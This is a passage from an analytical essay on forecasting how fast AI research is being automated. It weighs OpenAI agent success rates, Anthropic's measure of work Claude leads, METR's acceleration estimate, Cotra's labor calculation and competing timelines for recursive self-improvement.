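Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this reasoning to the whole economy. They first use American data to estimate how much past growth came from automation. They find that machines have improved much faster at their tasks than people have at theirs. Much of the gain from automation therefore comes from moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. They then project growth in a model where machines gradually take over tasks in producing both goods and ideas. Growth accelerates, but slowly, because it is limited by the tasks that people still do. By 2040, output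 is only about 4% higher than it would have been without the acceleration, and by 2060 about 19% higher.

This forecast depends as much on past rates of automation as on weak links. The same model would produce rapid growth if AI took over the remaining tasks in a few years instead of many decades. AI research, unlike the wider economy, also has few physical tasks. Economic models can therefore show how much the last tasks matter, but measurements from AI laboratories are better evidence of how fast AI is automating them.

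### Success rates at OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI published a second report on its researchers, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the company estimated how often its agents succeeded without human help between August 1 and October 18. The estimates were 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves finished models. A single average for "engineering" would hide this difference, and an agent that needed both skills would be limited by the weaker one.

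OpenAI also compared tasks by how long they would take a person. The last two rows of the table contain predictions for the longer tasks, based on the success rate for the shorter ones and assuming the longer tasks typically take twice as long.

| | March (%) | October (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2–4 hours | 23 | 46 |
| Tasks of 4–8 hours | 13 | 35 |
| Predicted for 4–8 hours if the risk of failure per hour is constant | 5 | 21 |
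| Predicted for 4–8 hours if the odds of success halve | 13 | 30 |

Success rates fell much less with task length than the multiplicative model predicts, and roughly in line with METR's time-horizon curve. Squaring the success rate for short tasks would therefore have made the forecast far too pessimistic. This doesn't establish that the agents became less likely to fail as they progressed through a task, since differences in difficulty between tasks produce the same pattern.

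OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents. If they had learned which tasks agents do well, success rates would have risen even with the same model. The change in assignments could also have lowered success rates, because people tend to assign harder tasks as agents improve. An evaluator could separate improvement in the agents from changes in the assignments by running the March and October agents on one fixed sample of tasks.

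The success rates in the September report also depend on an AI classifier, which decided whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI left out the cases where the classifier was uncertain, and if most of those were failures, the true success rates were lower. More than half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour range had needed at least one human intervention, so the success rate without help in that range was less than half the overall rate.

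Finally, the figures cover only work that someone chose to delegate. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by kind of research work, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. Planning produces little text, so this may understate how much agents contribute to it, but interviews also suggest that their contribution is small. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers still criticized the agents' judgment and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. They gave OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, some of the credit for important insights behind the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, so agents may be improving in this weak area too.

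### The share of work that Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* instead measures the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages and grouped them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

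In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that it completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any of it.

The Rundown AI notes that the index weights tasks by human working time, so Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of the speedup from the 26% of work that Claude led. If those tasks had taken people no time, research would have been only 1.35 times as fast. A larger speedup would have to come from the tasks where people and Claude worked together. For example, if 90% of the work went three times as fast, the whole would be 2.5 times as fast. The share of work that AI leads is therefore a poor guide to speed without measurements of how long each task now takes.

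The one-quarter figure is even less informative about whole projects. Claude would be leading a quarter of Anthropic's research if that work consisted of complete projects, but it might not be leading any project from beginning to end if the work consisted of one step in every four.

The growth from 1% to 26% in six months looks like a good basis for a forecast, but two points allow very different curves:

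| Assumption | When Claude leads all the work |
|---|---|
| The share keeps multiplying by 26 every six months | November 2026 |
| The odds keep growing at the same rate, as in an S-curve | About June 2027, for 99% |
| The share rises by the same number of points each month | Early 2028 |

All three curves also treat the remaining tasks like those Claude already leads, although Claude presumably took over the easier ones first. The ratings come from Claude itself, so they may change with each new rater. Measures of activity are even less informative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer per day, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

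### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

If AI is speeding up research, the products of that research should improve faster. METR tested this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with unusual access to Anthropic's data and staff. The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

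Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analysis choices gave estimates of the speedup ranging from 1.1x to 2.9x. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4x, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more to benchmarks. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It couldn't publish most of its best evidence because Anthropic redacted it to protect confidential information.

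Benchmark progress can accelerate for reasons other than AI automating research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies started training models to reason. AI agents were doing very little research then. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that part of the more recent jump came from Claude Mythos Preview being an unusually large model, in which case progress could slow again when compute returns to its trend.

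The Epoch index is also built from component tests. Its acceleration shows that models are gaining well-specified skills faster, but they may not be improving at whole projects at the same rate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on the index.

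METR has meanwhile been updating its tests of public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. This is a problem for forecasters because, under the multiplicative model, the last few points before 100% on a component score matter most. At that level, the remaining errors are too few to measure well and may be mistakes in the test.

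### From faster progress back to faster researchers

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, used it to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. The calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) has three steps:

1. Models improve through better methods and through more training compute. If progress doubled because of better methods alone, the methods must have been improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times.
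2. Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. If the two are equally important and combine as a geometric mean, making discoveries x times as fast without more experiments requires labor to be x² times as productive. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speedup, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for x and gets 4 to 9.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labor. This brings the estimate to about 10.

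A tenfold speedup here is equivalent to giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day. This is close to the speedup of about 12 that Anthropic's staff have informally reported, but people have overestimated such effects before, as METR's own survey research found. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had earlier called even a fourfold speedup of this kind very unlikely.

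The second step depends on r being close to zero. With r at −1 and equal weights, infinitely fast researchers could at most double the rate of discovery because they would be waiting for experiments, so extra labor alone could not have made methods improve 2.5 times as fast. If METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, AI labor must be better at making up for scarce experiments than Amdahl's law suggests, for instance by choosing more informative ones. If r is about −1, much of the acceleration must have come from something else. Without the redacted evidence, outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right.

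### How quickly the last bottlenecks might fall

Most forecasters accept that some research skills lag behind, but they disagree about how long the lag will last, so component scores alone can't settle the disagreement.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, expects it to be short. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel abandoned an earlier view that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics. Within months, AI solved math problems that people had failed to solve for decades, which is roughly what we would expect from the table at the start of this section when a skill crosses a threshold.

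Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's assessment similarly. "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Mowshowitz sees no clear bottleneck and says that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. Readers can't check this against METR's assessment because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra's extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, though a forecaster who expects a shortage of experiments has reason to doubt that it will.

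Mathematics may be a favorable case because a proof checker such as Lean can reject a wrong proof with near certainty, so an agent can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. Open-ended research has no comparable checker, and even mathematics needs more care without one. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts in October after finding a sign error.

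In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they see a widening gap between performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They also think people and organizations will change more slowly than the technology and so set the pace of its effects. In terms of Amdahl's law, even a perfect research agent would not speed up some of the work, such as deciding what to build, agreeing on it and putting it to use.

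The researcher Ege Erdil also expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. AI research could be automated much earlier even if Erdil is right about 2040, because full automation also includes work that has little in common with writing and testing programs.

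One reply to the more cautious forecasters is that research can speed up before it is fully automated, because people can fill the gaps. An agent that never finishes a project alone may still do 90% of it. If a person designs the experiment and corrects a few mistakes, the pair can have a high completion rate even when the agent's own rate is close to zero. METR (2026) raised this point against Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, whose argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. In a later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

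The reply is convincing about the present but a weaker guide to the future, because people have limited time. By October, OpenAI's agents were running for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI. If each workday needed two hours of checking, the checking alone would take more than 11 hours per researcher each day. Partial automation can therefore speed up research for a while and then stall until agents need less supervision. Better checkers would help most at that point, even if the agents' own work didn't improve.

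### What a forecast from component scores has to state

Suppose a forecaster predicts that by the end of 2027 an agent will succeed at 95% of attempts at each of the 20 steps in a project like the student's. That prediction alone allows any completion rate from zero to 95%, depending on how the failures overlap. With independent failures and no repair, the rate would be 36%. If the agent noticed half of its mistakes and retried those steps with the same chance of success, it would be 59%. To turn the component scores into a forecast that could turn out wrong, the forecaster has to supply the following:

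1. **The outcome.** A rate of unaided completion, the speed of a team of people and agents, and the share of tasks that AI leads can all rise at different times. A forecast should name one of them and say who or what decides whether a result is acceptable.
2. **The projects.** These include their length, their difficulty, and how many of them are of a kind that the agent's developers haven't prepared for.
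3. **The agent and its resources.** The scaffold, the budget, the number of attempts and the amount of human help can matter as much as the model.
4. **The combining model.** The forecaster should say which steps are necessary, how far failures overlap and how often the agent repairs them, and should test the model on whole projects that agents have already attempted.
5. **The slowest component.** An average trend is no substitute for a separate estimate of when the weakest skill will improve, including skills that no current test measures.
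6. **A range of dates.** It should cover different values of r, different numbers of steps and a longer wait for the last component, since each can move the date by years.

For the data-selection project, a forecaster could predict that by December 2027 a named type of agent, with $500 and no human help, will complete at least half of 100 similar projects, and that outside researchers who rerun the code will accept the agent's conclusions. The forecaster could add that the completion rate should pass 25% by mid-2027. If component scores rose on schedule but the agent missed that mark, the model that combines the scores would need revising before anyone extended the trend.
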